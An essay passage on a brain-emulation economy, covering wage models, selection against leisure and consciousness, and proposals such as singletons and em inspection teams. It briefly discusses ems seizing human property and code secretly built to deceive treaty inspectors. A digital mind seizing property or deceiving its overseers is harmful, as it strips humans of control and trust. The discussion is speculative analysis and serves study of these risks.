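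In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, the economist Philip Trammell points out that people who expect machines to ruin human wages often assume, without noticing, that doubling both robots and people would less than double output. Suppose instead that output is Y = AK + BL, where K is capital, including robots, L is human labour, and A and B measure their productivity. Adding robots then makes the economy larger but leaves the wage unchanged, because one more hour of human work still adds B. If output is Y = √(AK + BL), doubling both does less than double output, and the wage, B/(2√(AK + BL)), falls towards zero as robots multiply. This could happen if there was not enough land or energy for all of them. Trammell thinks the first kind of model is a reasonable approximation near present conditions, because natural resources account for a small share of output. But he also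 shows that wages can fall without any such shortage, if investors move capital out of the tools that people use and into production that needs no people.

Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that new technology can make up for a shortage of land for a while, but doubts that it can do so forever. Productivity growth of only 1% a year would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, he expects wages to fall until they barely cover the running costs of the cheapest worker, and a machine may need much less than a human. He put the chance of human wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within twenty years and two in three within a hundred.

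Other models give less gloomy results when machines are imperfect substitutes for people. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI lowers wages only if it can replace labour more easily than existing estimates suggest, as when the two are perfect substitutes. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds that wages may stagnate or grow without limit, depending partly on how easily one task can replace another. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), the outcome near full automation depends on whether machines raise the productivity of the remaining human workers faster than they take over those workers' tasks. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) drops the assumption that computing power is unlimited and finds that some essential physical work would then always need people.

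Ems have little reason to expect these exceptions to help them, because each copy is by design a perfect substitute for every other copy of the same person, and estimates based on present-day machines don't measure how easily one copy could replace another. In the models, low wages for ems also don't necessarily mean low wages for humans, at least while land and energy remain plentiful.

### Humans who live on their savings

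Bostrom imagined most biological humans living idly and in poverty, surrounded by anti-ageing medicine, virtual reality and other marvels they might be unable to afford. In her notes on this passage in *Superintelligence 18*, Grace said this outcome did not seem especially likely to her. She thought humans should do quite well if they have some investments, do not lose too much of their property to theft or trickery, and their population does not grow too fast. She did not think the risk of failing to meet these conditions was very large.

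Hanson was more optimistic still, writing in 1994 that ordinary people could stop working "yet get richer and richer". He thought ems would borrow to buy their hardware and spend much of their earnings repaying the lenders. Anyone who owned shares in the lending companies would receive part of those repayments, which could more than make up for a lost salary. He advised readers to spread their wealth across shares and property, and to look for ways to trade part of their future wages for other assets. He expected their descendants to be rich but to hold a declining share of the world's wealth.

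Caplan thought Hanson had made good news sound frightening. If humans owned most of the world's assets, they would be "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge", much as shareholders are today. But he thought this would last only if ems were docile. If they were as human as Hanson supposed, even a 0.5% chance that any one generation of ems would seize human property would add up to about 40% over a calendar year. His figure requires about a hundred em generations a year. In Hanson's forecast, a typical em lives through a thousand years in a calendar year, which is forty generations of twenty-five years. That would lower the risk to about 18%, which is still alarming. Both calculations treat every generation as equally likely to rebel, however well earlier ones had got on with humans.

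People with no savings would have the worst prospects. If computers compete with farms for land, as Barnett imagines, food becomes expensive and landowners become rich. Wages might then not cover food for people who own neither land nor shares. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Grace quotes in *Superintelligence 17*, expected the rich to go on hiring people as motivators, companions and personal servants. These jobs would help only if customers preferred humans to ems that were just as charming and much cheaper.

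Hanson recognised that many people would not prepare and would later ask politicians to help them. Grace's notes include a proposal for the government to buy every citizen a portfolio of shares at eighteen. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing out what it earns. If only biological humans were eligible, such a scheme would avoid the bankruptcy that Bostrom described, because humans cannot copy themselves. It would also mean taxing an economy run by ems to give humans an income that the ems could not have.

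## Would leisure, love, art and consciousness survive selection for productivity?

If ems earn little more than their hardware costs, they can keep a habit only if it raises their output enough to pay for the computing power it uses. Hanson thinks many human habits would. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, he wrote that Alexander had "too little respect for the functionality of human behaviors and mind design". People rest, daydream and fall in love partly because doing so helped their ancestors compete. He therefore expected employers to repair and reuse such habits rather than delete them and start again.

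Hanson argued that workers who take breaks get more done, and that this doesn't seem to depend much on how motivated they are. A wandering mind neglects the current task but helps a worker notice hidden problems and opportunities. Workers who attend only to their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build alliances and play office politics, and love and sex help people form and keep alliances. Hanson doubted that even Alexander would get much more done if he took drugs to forget sex and daydream less.

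### When an employer can replace a tired worker

Hanson's case is easiest to check for rest, because he gave figures. In a passage of *The Age of Em* that Alexander quotes in his *Book Review*, Hanson says that fatigue lowers a worker's performance by about 0.1% a minute and that rest restores it at 1% a minute. At these rates, a worker needs six minutes of rest to recover from an hour's work, so breaks take up roughly a tenth of the working day.

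Breaks are well worth taking for anyone who has to keep working. If performance kept falling at the same rate, someone who worked twelve hours without stopping would finish at 28% of their starting level.

An employer could instead end a tired em and start a rested copy. The table uses Hanson's figures to compare an em that works twelve hours of each subjective day with a series of copies that each work for one hour. It ignores the cost of starting a copy.

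| Arrangement | Share of running time spent working | Average performance at work | Output, compared with a worker who never tires or stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| One em with breaks, sleep and free time | 45% | 97% | 44% |
| One em with breaks but no sleep or free time | 91% | 97% | 88% |
| A fresh copy every hour | 100% | 97% | 97% |

The fresh copies do about 2.2 times as much work for the same money as the em that goes home in the evening. This fits Hanson's estimate that short-lived copies cut costs by a factor of two or three. Nearly all the saving comes from cutting sleep and free time, and very little from cutting breaks.

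Each fresh copy has to find out where the last one stopped. If this takes more than about five minutes of each hour, the employer would do better to let one copy take breaks and work the whole day. Sleep and free time are much harder to justify, because keeping the same em overnight would benefit the employer only if forgetting the previous day wasted at least about half of each day's work.

Some jobs would pass that test. Hanson suggests that a very fast em, or a small team, might spend a subjective lifetime building a single software system, which a worker who started afresh each morning could not do. But he expects short-lived copies to do most of the work, so long-lived workers with leisure time would be a minority.

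Alexander mentions that an employer could give an em a week off without waiting a week for it, by running it a thousand times faster so that it came back after ten minutes. The holiday would still use a full week's worth of computing, because the cost of running an em rises with its speed, so the employer would save time but not money.

Selection for productivity threatens the time for leisure more than the desire for it. An employer has little need to edit copies that will be gone in an hour, and the template they are copied from has to be rested and in good spirits. Millions of copies could therefore still love music but never have time to listen to it.

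### What experiments on breaks and daydreaming found

In *Self-Detrimental Avoidance of Rest*, Schubert and Wang (2025) tested the value of breaks on 832 lower-income online workers in South Africa. The workers did a tiring attention task in ten-minute segments. After two segments, the researchers asked them whether they wanted to work or rest during the third, then randomly assigned nearly all of them to one or the other. Those who rested listened to a relaxing recording. In the last two segments, they earned 23% more than those who had kept working, which made up for the pay they had missed.

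They broke even only because the later segments paid more. If every segment had paid the same, a 23% gain in two of them would not have made up for losing another. The researchers had chosen the task because it tires people quickly.

Only 19% of the workers had wanted the break. Those who did not get one predicted, on average, that resting would lower their total earnings by about 5%. It raised them by about 9%, partly because workers received a small payment for listening to the recording. People with a strong work ethic were less likely to choose rest, so an employer who copied the keenest workers might end up with ones who misjudged how much rest they needed. But the employer could check their judgement by starting two copies from the same saved state, giving only one a break, and comparing their output.

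Other research is less clear. *Give me a break!* (Albulescu, Macsinga and colleagues, 2022) combined 22 samples totalling 2,335 people. Short breaks made people feel more energetic and less tired, each by about a third of a standard deviation, but had no statistically significant effect on performance overall. USC Viterbi's *New Study Finds Taking Breaks Boosts Team Performance* (2018) describes research on thousands of people playing a team video game. Their performance fell by 8 to 10% over a session, and those who took regular breaks tended to do better. The players chose when to stop, so those who took breaks may have differed in other ways. Hanson is right that tired people often need rest, but how much they gain from it depends on the task, and his fixed rates are only a rough guide.

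The evidence for daydreaming is weaker. *The Role of Mind Wandering During Incubation* (2025) describes an influential experiment by Baird and colleagues, who asked people to think of unusual uses for objects, then try again after a break. During the break, one group did a demanding memory task, another did an easy one and a third sat quietly. A fourth group had no break. Only the group with the easy task improved. *Balancing spontaneous and controlled thought* (2026) notes that this group also reported more thoughts unrelated to what they were doing, but it describes the evidence on daydreaming's benefit as mixed. Baird's team asked people about their daydreaming afterwards. Smeekens and Kane instead interrupted people during the break to ask what they were thinking about, and did not find the same benefit.

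Even if the original result is right, it is limited evidence that leisure would survive. The people who sat quietly did not improve, so an employer might get the benefit by alternating hard tasks with easy ones. Daydreaming is also most strongly linked with creativity when it is playful or involves planning, so an employer who could identify gloomy daydreams would have a reason to suppress them. And thinking of new uses for an object is quite different from noticing a problem that nobody had asked about, which is what Hanson had in mind.

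Ems can also share what they discover. If daydreaming leads to a better way to draft contracts, a firm needs only a few daydreamers, who can tell a million others. Hanson's argument therefore gives good reason to expect that some ems would daydream, but not that most would.

### Removing the need for rest

A faithful emulation of a brain would get tired because the brain does. But an engineer who understood fatigue could try to reverse the changes that cause it while keeping the memories of the morning's work. Success would depend on how far fatigue and memory involve separate changes in the brain. If it worked, even a long-lived em would not need breaks.

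By Hanson's figures, this would raise output during working hours by about a tenth. One reader of *Alexander on Age of Em* explained why such a small improvement could spread through an entire industry. No company would refuse an em that did the same work with 10% less processing power. If the researchers who made the edit charged a licence fee of 5% of the edited ems' wages, they would receive 5% of the industry's wages until somebody made a better em. Such fees would attract more researchers.

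Hanson expects ems to be edited. He thinks wages would fall close to the cost of hardware by the time there were a thousand scanned humans and a thousand useful "tweaks" to their minds. He disagrees with Alexander about which tweaks would be profitable. An edit that made daydreams more productive would spread just as fast as one that stopped them, so no one can predict from fierce competition alone which of the two to expect.

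### Friends, lovers and colleagues

Office politics is the weakest of Hanson's examples. A worker who flatters the boss may win a promotion over a colleague, but the firm gains nothing. An employer deciding which em to copy a million times would care about what the whole team produces. Hanson expects ems to spend less effort than people do now on gaming a firm's evaluations and more on being useful, partly because clans would have reputations to protect and might own shares in the firms.

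Trust between colleagues is more valuable to an employer. Hanson expects firms to copy whole teams together, and in large labour markets the members would start together, end or retire together, and mostly socialise with one another. They could spend years becoming friends once, and every copy of the team would then start work with those friendships already formed. A team that lasted a day would hardly need to maintain them, so friendship would survive there mostly as something the members remembered.

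Romantic love might survive for similar reasons. Hanson predicts that ems would tend to be married, because married people are more productive. But rather than marriage making people productive, employers and spouses may look for the same qualities, such as being reliable and easy to get along with. If so, an employer could reduce an em's interest in romance without making the em less productive. Hanson thinks demand for sex and lasting relationships would probably continue.

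In Hanson's scenario, some lovers would be "open source", meaning that anyone could run a copy. He reasoned that an equal relationship should be worth at least about half as much per minute as time with the best of these lovers, presumably because someone who runs a copied lover pays for two minds instead of one. Open-source lovers would guarantee every em an attractive partner, but an em on a subsistence wage would have little time to spend with one, because an hour with a lover uses as much hardware as an hour of work.

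### Art and play as signals

People dance, joke, write poetry and throw parties, and their Stone Age ancestors did many similar things. In his 2004 paper, Bostrom considered whether such habits survive because they are hard to fake. Only a healthy peacock can carry a large tail, so peahens can rely on the tail as a sign of good genes. Similarly, writing good poetry shows intelligence, and giving lavish parties shows wealth. If ems also needed to prove their abilities, art might survive even though it produced nothing useful.

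Bostrom couldn't rule this out, but he had several doubts. One was that many of the most extravagant displays in nature help animals attract mates. Ems reproduce by copying, so they don't need to impress a partner to have descendants, though they might still want to impress employers and friends.

There may also be better ways to prove one's qualities. Bostrom pointed out that professional lenders already rely more on bank statements than on designer suits and Rolex watches. In future, an auditor might inspect a mind directly and certify its abilities. Such a certificate would still be hard to fake, but getting one honestly could take much less effort than practising the violin for years.

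Much of this would be possible without anyone understanding how a mind works. An employer could test whether an em can do a job by running a copy for an hour. Hanson describes another method, for an em that wants to persuade another em without revealing a secret. Each puts a short-lived copy of itself into a sealed "safe", where the copies can discuss the secret freely. Only a single yes or no comes out, from which the other em learns whether it would agree if it knew the secret. This would be more convincing than any display of wealth or talent.

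Bostrom was still unsure whether the displays themselves would have value. Music and humour make life better in themselves, but people also prove their status through expensive fashions and gang violence. At the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, a people of the Pacific Northwest, rival chiefs publicly destroyed huge amounts of their wealth. Bostrom thought future minds might signal in ways that nobody today would value.

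Hanson's forecast partly supports him. Hanson expects ems to show off less than people do now, because they would be poorer and would know each other better. Someone who has already met hundreds of copies of an em has little to learn about it from its poetry. But Hanson also expects clans to pay some young members to do impressive things that many older copies could boast about. Art could survive this way, but a few performers would make it for everyone else.

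### Does consciousness do any work?

Bostrom mentioned that consciousness too might survive as a signal of something else. This seems unlikely, since other people can observe only what a mind does. The survival of consciousness depends more on whether it makes a mind better at its work.

Perhaps consciousness helps a mind learn and make decisions, in which case an unconscious worker might learn more slowly or make worse decisions. Or perhaps it merely accompanies learning and deciding in human brains, and another kind of mind could do both just as well without feeling anything.

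Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025) explain in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness* that natural selection acts only on behaviour and its effects, so it cannot favour a feeling that changes nothing. In their example, if feeling pain from a burn is what teaches an animal to avoid fire, an animal that felt no pain might pull away at first but later go back. Employers who chose ems by their output would likewise preserve a feeling only if its loss affected their work.

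But a useful trait can sometimes be replaced. Fitch and colleagues compare the study of consciousness to the study of flight. Feathers help birds fly, but bats and helicopters fly without them. They argue that researchers learn more by asking what feathers do than by looking for a theory of everything that flies. Applied to ems, the comparison suggests that even if consciousness is essential to how a human brain works, engineers could find a cheaper mechanism that does the same job without it.

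In *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles*, Newen and Montemayor (2025) think the most basic form of consciousness, which includes pain and hunger, works as an alarm. When someone touches a hot stove, the hand pulls back before the pain begins. The pain then makes the person rest the hand while it heals and avoid the stove in future. On their account, a second form, in which a person can focus on one thing among several, supports more advanced learning and decisions. The third, awareness of one's own mind and other people's, makes long-term planning possible.

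Ems might need some of these much less than people do. An em has no hand to burn, so it may have less need for pain. A copy that lasts an hour has little use for long-term plans, and in Bostrom's story about outsourcing, ems hire a module to make their plans. Focused attention would probably be the most useful, because most skilled jobs require it. Newen and Montemayor accept that a body could in principle produce an emergency reaction without conscious experience, so even useful pain might be replaceable.

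Other researchers are more sceptical. Newen and Montemayor quote the philosopher David Rosenthal, who thinks the consciousness of mental states probably arose as a by-product of other mental processes, because it is so hard to find a credible function for it. Humphrey (2025), in *Phenomenal consciousness*, argues that felt experience evolved late, long after animals had brains that could share information widely between their parts. His evidence comes partly from blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex say they cannot see an object but can still respond to it. He still thinks felt experience gives animals important psychological benefits. Blindsight shows that a brain can do some visual work without the usual experience of seeing, but not that it could do a whole job that way.

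Whether consciousness would survive selection for productivity remains an open question. *How to Live in the Moment* (2025) reports that leading researchers have not agreed on what consciousness is, what it does, or which parts of the brain produce it.

### Editing a mind one part at a time

Suppose engineers replace small parts of an em with cheaper ones and keep each change if the em works as well as before. If consciousness does something that no other mechanism can do, removing it will lower the em's output in jobs that need it, so the engineers will undo the change and consciousness will survive in those jobs. If a cheaper mechanism can do the same work, consciousness will survive only until someone finds that mechanism.

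If consciousness is a by-product of the way human brains are built, a change made for efficiency might remove it by accident without anyone noticing. The em would do the same work and still say that it enjoyed the work, because the parts that produce its speech would receive the same signals. The engineers would therefore have no reason to undo the change. They would also have had no reason to remove consciousness deliberately, because an experience that does nothing takes up no hardware of its own.

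Caplan complained on Econlib that Hanson claims to avoid questions about the mind but builds his whole book on the assumption that ems are as human as anyone else. That assumption is a reasonable starting point for a close copy of a brain, though some people doubt that any computer could be conscious. But each replacement makes the em less like the original brain, which weakens the reason for the assumption even if the em behaves the same.

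How far the replacements would go depends partly on whether human-sized minds remain efficient. An em that drafts contracts has to pay for its whole brain, including any parts the job does not use. If engineers could remove a tenth of the brain without affecting the contracts, the em's rent would fall by about a tenth, so everyone has a reason to look for parts to remove.

Hanson thinks brain emulations, or "ems", are unlikely to lose any major human ability completely, at least at first, because the brain is so complex. He expects them to have weaker inclinations towards activities such as art, sex and parenting, and says some brain regions might grow or shrink. He expects the longest-lasting features to be those that support social life, those that humans share with most other mammals, and those that act as shared standards.

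The idea of shared standards is a good reply to Bostrom's story about outsourcing, in which standardisation helps to break up whole minds. Ems would already share a standard, because they all talk, negotiate and cooperate in human ways. An em that abandoned these ways would have trouble working with the rest, even if it thought more efficiently on its own.

Such standards can last a long time, but coming first is not enough to keep them in place. A group of modules that worked mainly with one another would not need to be compatible with humanlike ems. If these modules were cheap enough, other firms would have a reason to adopt their standard, and each adoption would make the human standard less useful. Hanson's argument therefore makes it likely that human-sized minds would survive for a while, but it does not show that they would stay efficient forever.

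### What would go first

Free time would disappear first for most ems, because an employer can eliminate it by copying a rested worker. Much of the learning and friendship that depend on living for years would disappear with it. Parenting would also become rare almost at once, because firms that can copy trained adults have little need for children. Hanson expects the few em children to be something like celebrities, since so many copies would later remember their lives.

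Small edits would come next, such as the changes to sexual desire and concentration that Alexander expected. Ems would still have human minds at this stage. Giving them free time and undoing the edits could probably restore most of what they had lost, as long as nobody had deleted the original files.

Removing whole abilities, such as the capacity for love or curiosity, or splitting minds into modules would require a much better understanding of the brain. If close copies of human brains are conscious, consciousness would probably take even longer to disappear, since engineers would have to replace or rearrange whatever produces it. Even that could take little calendar time, because a researcher who thinks a thousand times as fast as a human does a century of work in about five weeks.

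Some kinds of consciousness might last longer than others. Newen and Montemayor argue that basic feelings such as pain do not depend on the cortex, the outer layer of the brain that supports more complex thought. They point to children born without a cortex who seem to feel comfort and distress. Humans also appear to share these feelings with other mammals, which puts them among the features Hanson expects to last longest.

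If they are right, engineers who stripped down a mind to save money might remove its interest in art, its curiosity and its plans for the future but leave its ability to suffer. That worker would be worse off than Alexander's contented drudge or a machine that felt nothing. Engineers might avoid this if pain had no use in an em's work and was easy to remove. But if fear or discomfort kept the worker's attention on the job, engineers would have a reason to leave it in.

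## Could good values withstand competition, or could competition be stopped?

Employers who care only about output would keep whatever makes ems productive, including fear, and discard the rest. But a competitor who wants a future full of happy people could work, save and expand as hard as any rival, then spend the proceeds on that goal once it was safe. If enough competitors did this, even a harsh economy might lead to a good future. If competitors could not do this, people would have to stop the competition or change its rules.

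### Patient altruists

In 2013, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that competition would favour people who care about the distant future. In *Should we expect the future to be good?*, Crawford (2024) later set out and criticised this argument. Suppose one person wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of himself. Both need resources and neither can let the other take everything, so they will act in much the same way for a long time, and selection will not favour the selfish one.

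Christiano thought selection would favour patience instead. Patient investors earn more than those who want to spend now, so they eventually own most of the wealth. Likewise, he expected the most influential people in a thousand years to be those who care today about what happens then. He thought selfish wishes would lose influence because they mostly concern the near future. He expected the remaining long-term wishes to be largely altruistic, and close enough to his own that the result might be ten times worse than his ideal but probably not a thousand times worse.

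Christiano had two explanations for why history does not look like this. Animals hardly plan ahead, so evolution could only give them stronger drives to eat, fight and breed. Humans do plan, but they cannot pass on their values reliably. Children disagree with their parents, and a charity has to hire from the general public, so its aims slowly drift towards those of its staff. Minds that could copy themselves exactly would not have this problem, so in Christiano's account copying would allow good values to last, although it is also what makes the em economy so dangerous in Bostrom's.

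He saw no reason to expect productive minds to be happy, and thought that without deliberate effort most resources might go to machines that felt nothing. He relied on altruists keeping some share of the wealth, and suspected that even 1% would account for most of the good in the world. When readers pressed him, he conceded that values might change for the worse during the move to machine minds. He put the chance of handling this well at more than 50% but less than 90%. One reader also asked whether a mind built to keep its values fixed might be too inefficient to survive.

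Crawford examined the argument with the replicator equation, a standard tool for tracking groups that multiply at different rates. If x is a group's share of the population, f is its rate of spread, and f̄ is the average rate, then dx/dt = x(f − f̄), so a group's share grows whenever it spreads faster than average. If altruists start as 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5, while everyone else spreads at a rate of 1, they make up about 10% after five years and 60% after ten.

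But religious and political fanatics care about the distant future too. Crawford added a group of fanatics that starts at 0.2% and spreads at a rate of 1.8. The altruists' share now rises to just over 20% and then falls. Continuing the calculation to the twentieth year leaves the altruists with about 1% and the fanatics with nearly everything else.

Crawford did not claim that any group would keep the highest rate forever. Altruists may have more accurate beliefs and be better at compromise, while fanatics recruit well in frightening times and are readier to seize power. Because altruists worry about being wrong, they have reason to hesitate before doing anything irreversible. People with short-term aims may not hesitate, and can change the distant future without considering it. Crawford concluded that nobody has a principled way to assign a probability to a good future.

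The point about carelessness applies especially to ems. An employer who edits a million workers to improve this month's profits may shape later generations of ems as much as someone with a thousand-year plan, because other employers will copy whatever works.

### Eudaimonians and Locusts

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi credits Carl Shulman with the earliest version he knows of this strategy of competing first and spending later. In 2012, Shulman applied it to an imagined race to settle space between two civilisations that start expanding at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into large numbers of people with rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible.

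Both send out probes that build more probes at each star they reach. Such a probe needs engines, fuel, shielding and factories, and an enormous store of technical and astronomical data. The Eudaimonians also have to include an instruction to start creating good lives once the expansion is over. Shulman supposed that this might add a billionth to the data, and that the data might be a small part of the probe's total mass. The instruction might then slow the probe by one part in a trillion. While the Locusts travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by

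10,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000,000 = 0.01 light years.

Differences in the distance between stars, or an unlucky collision, would matter far more. The two civilisations would therefore end up with roughly equal shares of space. Shulman thought this could be half as good as the Eudaimonians having all of it.

The result depends on the race being finite. The universe is expanding, and galaxies more than some billions of light years away are receding too fast for anyone to reach, so a tiny disadvantage doesn't have time to become a large one. If there were endless unclaimed galaxies in every direction, the Locusts would eventually get ahead, surround the Eudaimonians and take almost everything beyond them. Shulman also expected probes to check their instructions against spare copies, so that random errors would hardly ever turn a Eudaimonian into a Locust.

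The Eudaimonians would have to behave like Locusts for most of the race, taking apart a whole solar system if that sped up the probes at the frontier even slightly. They could stop once there was little left to claim. Hanson agreed that the strategy could work for somebody who controlled a large part of the frontier at the start, but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe was different from finding a human who had it.

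Another reader worried that settled stars might need defences that used a lot of resources, and that the probes sent to settle them might be able to suffer. Shulman thought the probes would have little computing capacity, so anything they felt would matter little compared with the lives that came later.

### From the frontier to the labour market

The Eudaimonians lose so little by having good intentions because they don't use the instruction until the race is over. An em clan could copy this part of the plan by storing the file of a member who loves music, sending edited copies out to work, and running the original again when times were better.

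The clan would still have to pay for the better times, and it could save nothing towards them on a subsistence wage. If its members cost even 1% more to run than equally productive rivals, and pay had fallen to the rivals' costs, the clan could not cover its rent. Workers would therefore lose their jobs over a slight disadvantage that would only delay a probe.

Owners are in a much better position. Suppose a clan lives on investments that double every three weeks, as in Hanson's forecast, and spends enough on music to slow their growth by 1%. It would have about 11% less than a clan that spent nothing on music after one year, and about 70% less after ten. Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two, so a rich clan could keep its tastes and most of its relative wealth throughout.

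The race to colonise space ends when nobody can reach any more unclaimed galaxies, but competition in a labour market has no such end, because somebody can always offer to do the same work for less. An em could stop competing only if it owned the computer it runs on, and only for as long as nobody took that computer away. Shulman's argument therefore gives some hope for ems and humans who own property, if the law protects it, but very little for the great majority of ems, who would live on wages.

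### Agreeing not to compete

Competitors who can see where they are heading can perhaps agree to stop. A blogger replying to Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* thought Alexander had underestimated how often people do this. The blogger pointed out that even real prisoners often cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other. People who deal with one another repeatedly have still more reason to cooperate, and most people are not perfectly selfish.

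The reply took one of Alexander's own examples, a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm earns $1,000 a month, but its waste costs every farm on the lake, including itself, $1 a month, so the waste from all thousand wipes out their earnings. A filter costs $300 a month, so if every farm runs one, they each make $700. But a farm that switches its filter off makes $999 while the others make $699, so the rest are tempted to follow. The reply's solution is a contract that takes effect only if all thousand owners sign, with fines for anyone who breaks it. An owner who refuses to sign can expect to earn nothing, while one who signs can expect $700.

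Such a contract would work on a lake, where everybody knows who the farmers are and a court can fine them. Ems could make a similar contract not to delete their love of music or undercut one another's wages. But one clan that stayed out could fill the market with its own copies, perhaps from a country whose courts did not recognise the contract. The blogger was fairly sure that present-day problems of this kind have solutions, but did not try to find one for the em economy. He listed it with badly designed superintelligence as a problem that nobody yet knew how to deal with.

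### Why Bostrom would not leave it to the market

People who value love and art can already spend their own money on them. Bostrom gave three reasons why this might not be enough for eudaemonic agents, the beings in his 2004 paper who are conscious and do some things for their own sake.

One problem was theft. If competitors without eudaemonic interests became very powerful, they might take the eudaemonic agents' property in a coup, in a series of small raids, or by persuading governments to pass unfair laws. The eudaemonic agents might steal too, but they would be less productive and would probably lose more than they gained. Even perfect enforcement of property rights would protect only what someone already owned, so unclaimed space would go to whoever arrived first.

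The ems' values might also drift. If 1% of those who cared about art and friendship lost interest in each generation, and none regained it, just over a third would still care after a hundred generations. Bostrom suggested that an em could guard against this by authorising trusted friends, or an earlier copy of itself, to reverse any change that it would have rejected beforehand. Such a pact would help the ems who wanted it but would not bind anyone else.

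The last reason was free riding. A million people might all want eudaemonic agents to exist in the distant future. But each knows that one contribution will make almost no difference, so they all spend their money on something else, and the eudaemonic agents die out. Christiano's altruists would be less prone to this, because they want as many happy lives as possible and each one they pay for counts. Free riding is a more serious problem among people who would merely be sorry if such lives disappeared.

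### Changing which traits succeed

Bostrom concluded that preventing ruthless competitors from coming into existence could not work by itself. Ems could check every copy against the original, which would rule out random errors. But minds also change as they learn, gain new abilities or combine modules in new ways, and a society that banned all of this would be stagnant. Also, some people alive now would gladly give up leisure to multiply, and he saw no practical and ethical way to make them disappear.

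He preferred to change the conditions of competition so that eudaemonic agents would succeed in at least part of the economy. Banning the outsourcing of mental work would be wasteful, because modules would do many jobs much better, so he proposed taxing outsourcing and subsidizing whole minds.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a computer running a whole em produces $20 of work a day. The same computer running modules would produce $24 in six jobs out of ten and $30 in the other four. Without intervention, modules take every job. Now suppose the government charges $3 a day for each computer that runs modules and pays $2 a day for each one that runs an em.

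| | Whole em, with subsidy | Modules, after tax | Who gets the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six jobs in ten | $22 | $21 | Ems |
| Four jobs in ten | $22 | $27 | Modules |

The tax exactly covers the subsidy, and modules do only the work at which they are much better. Bostrom did not want to get rid of every unconscious worker, because he thought many would be harmless and useful, as other species are to humans, and might make the eudaemonic agents richer.

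However, the policy lowers average output in the example from $26.40 to $24 per computer, or about 9%. If that slowed the country's growth by 9%, and a rival without the tax doubled its economy every three weeks, the rival's economy would be three times as large as the country's after one year and about nine times as large after two.

Bostrom thought that only a singleton could control evolution. A country that favours eudaemonic agents produces less than it could, so selection starts again among countries, and those that care only about growth pull ahead. He added that governments might foresee this and abandon the policy before they had lost anything. A singleton has no outside rivals, so it can be less productive without falling behind.

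Bostrom considered whether eudaemonic agents might survive a war for resources without a singleton. Unlike plants and animals, they could ally with stronger parties, perhaps using technology to make the commitment permanent. Some might end up on the winning side and be safe for good. But the winning alliance would then be a singleton, formed through a ruinous war.

Bostrom used the word "singleton" broadly, to cover a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a very powerful machine, a stable alliance, or even a moral code that everyone shared and enforced. A singleton might interfere very little in people's lives. *What is a Singleton?* lists other problems it could solve, including arms races and a rush to settle space that used up most of the resources the settlers found.

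### Groups of loyal copies

The copying that drives wages down might also make a singleton easier to form. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described groups of related ems whose members are willing to die for the group's shared aims. He called them superorganisms, by analogy with ant colonies.

Some people could found such a group with almost no change in human nature. Shulman cited a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted, or leaned towards, the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. People who hold this view might be as calm about the end of a copy as Hanson's ems are. A soldier who would die for her country once might do so a hundred million times if other copies could carry out her plans.

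He expected these groups to do very well in an unregulated market. Their members would not resist when the group replaced them with fresher or better-trained copies. A loyal group would also limit its own numbers without needing the law. This would help inventors, because someone who improves an em's mind earns little if the improved em multiplies until its wages collapse, and patents would be hard to enforce.

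Shulman was especially worried about war. Suppose either of two countries could destroy the other with a surprise attack, but the retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would consider those deaths a disaster, but a superorganism could replace its dead members from saved files, using captured hardware, and might consider the losses no worse than the deletion of copies on a normal day.

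Governments could use the same loyalty to keep order. They could test a saved em thoroughly, make billions of copies to serve as officials and police, and replace each copy after a short period of work, before its views could change. There could be one such officer for every other resident.

Rival governments might also be able to trust one another. Under Shulman's proposal, each would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, which would look for treaty violations worldwide. The teams would work inside a program whose code everyone could read. They could send only short public messages, so a spy could not hide much in them. They would also regularly return to their saved state, forgetting the secrets they had seen. If enough governments joined, they would together form a singleton. Shulman thought ems would have a strong motive to try to form one, because otherwise they would face the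 ruthless competition Bostrom described.

Hanson disagreed in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He pointed out that species and human organisations achieve strong loyalty in small groups and much less in large ones. Copies that do different jobs must adapt to them, and nobody may know how to merge what they have learned. Restarting them all from one file would keep them loyal but make them worse at their work, since the em that is best on average may not be the best at any particular job. He thought contracts, trade and property could provide most of the same benefits more cheaply. An em could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for hardware, which requires much less than devotion to a group.

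Hanson accepted that copies of one trained worker would find it easier to cooperate, but saw no reason for their group to grow to the size of a civilisation. This is a good objection to the idea that one family of copies will outgrow all the others, but a weaker one to the inspection teams, because the governments that send them can keep their different aims and need only believe the inspectors' reports.

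Checking the software that inspectors rely on may be hard. Assadi describes a 2015 contest in which programmers wrote code to verify that objects presented for nuclear disarmament were real warheads. The code had to cheat secretly while looking innocent to expert readers. The winning program could pass an object that contained very little nuclear material. Anyone who hid similar code in the software around an inspection team could deceive every copy of the team at once.

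At the end of the chapter of *Superintelligence* on competing powers, Bostrom suggested that even if no one dominated when machine intelligence first arrived, a second leap in technology might give one power a decisive lead. For example, ems doing research could build an AI that was able to improve itself. He also discussed superorganisms and unification by treaty. The competition he feared might therefore be temporary, but whoever ended it would first have come through a period of intense selection. Shulman argued in his 2010 paper that if a singleton was likely to form later, people should choose and test the first ems very carefully, so that those who eventually formed it still had recognisably human values.

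### Three ways to avoid an unchosen future

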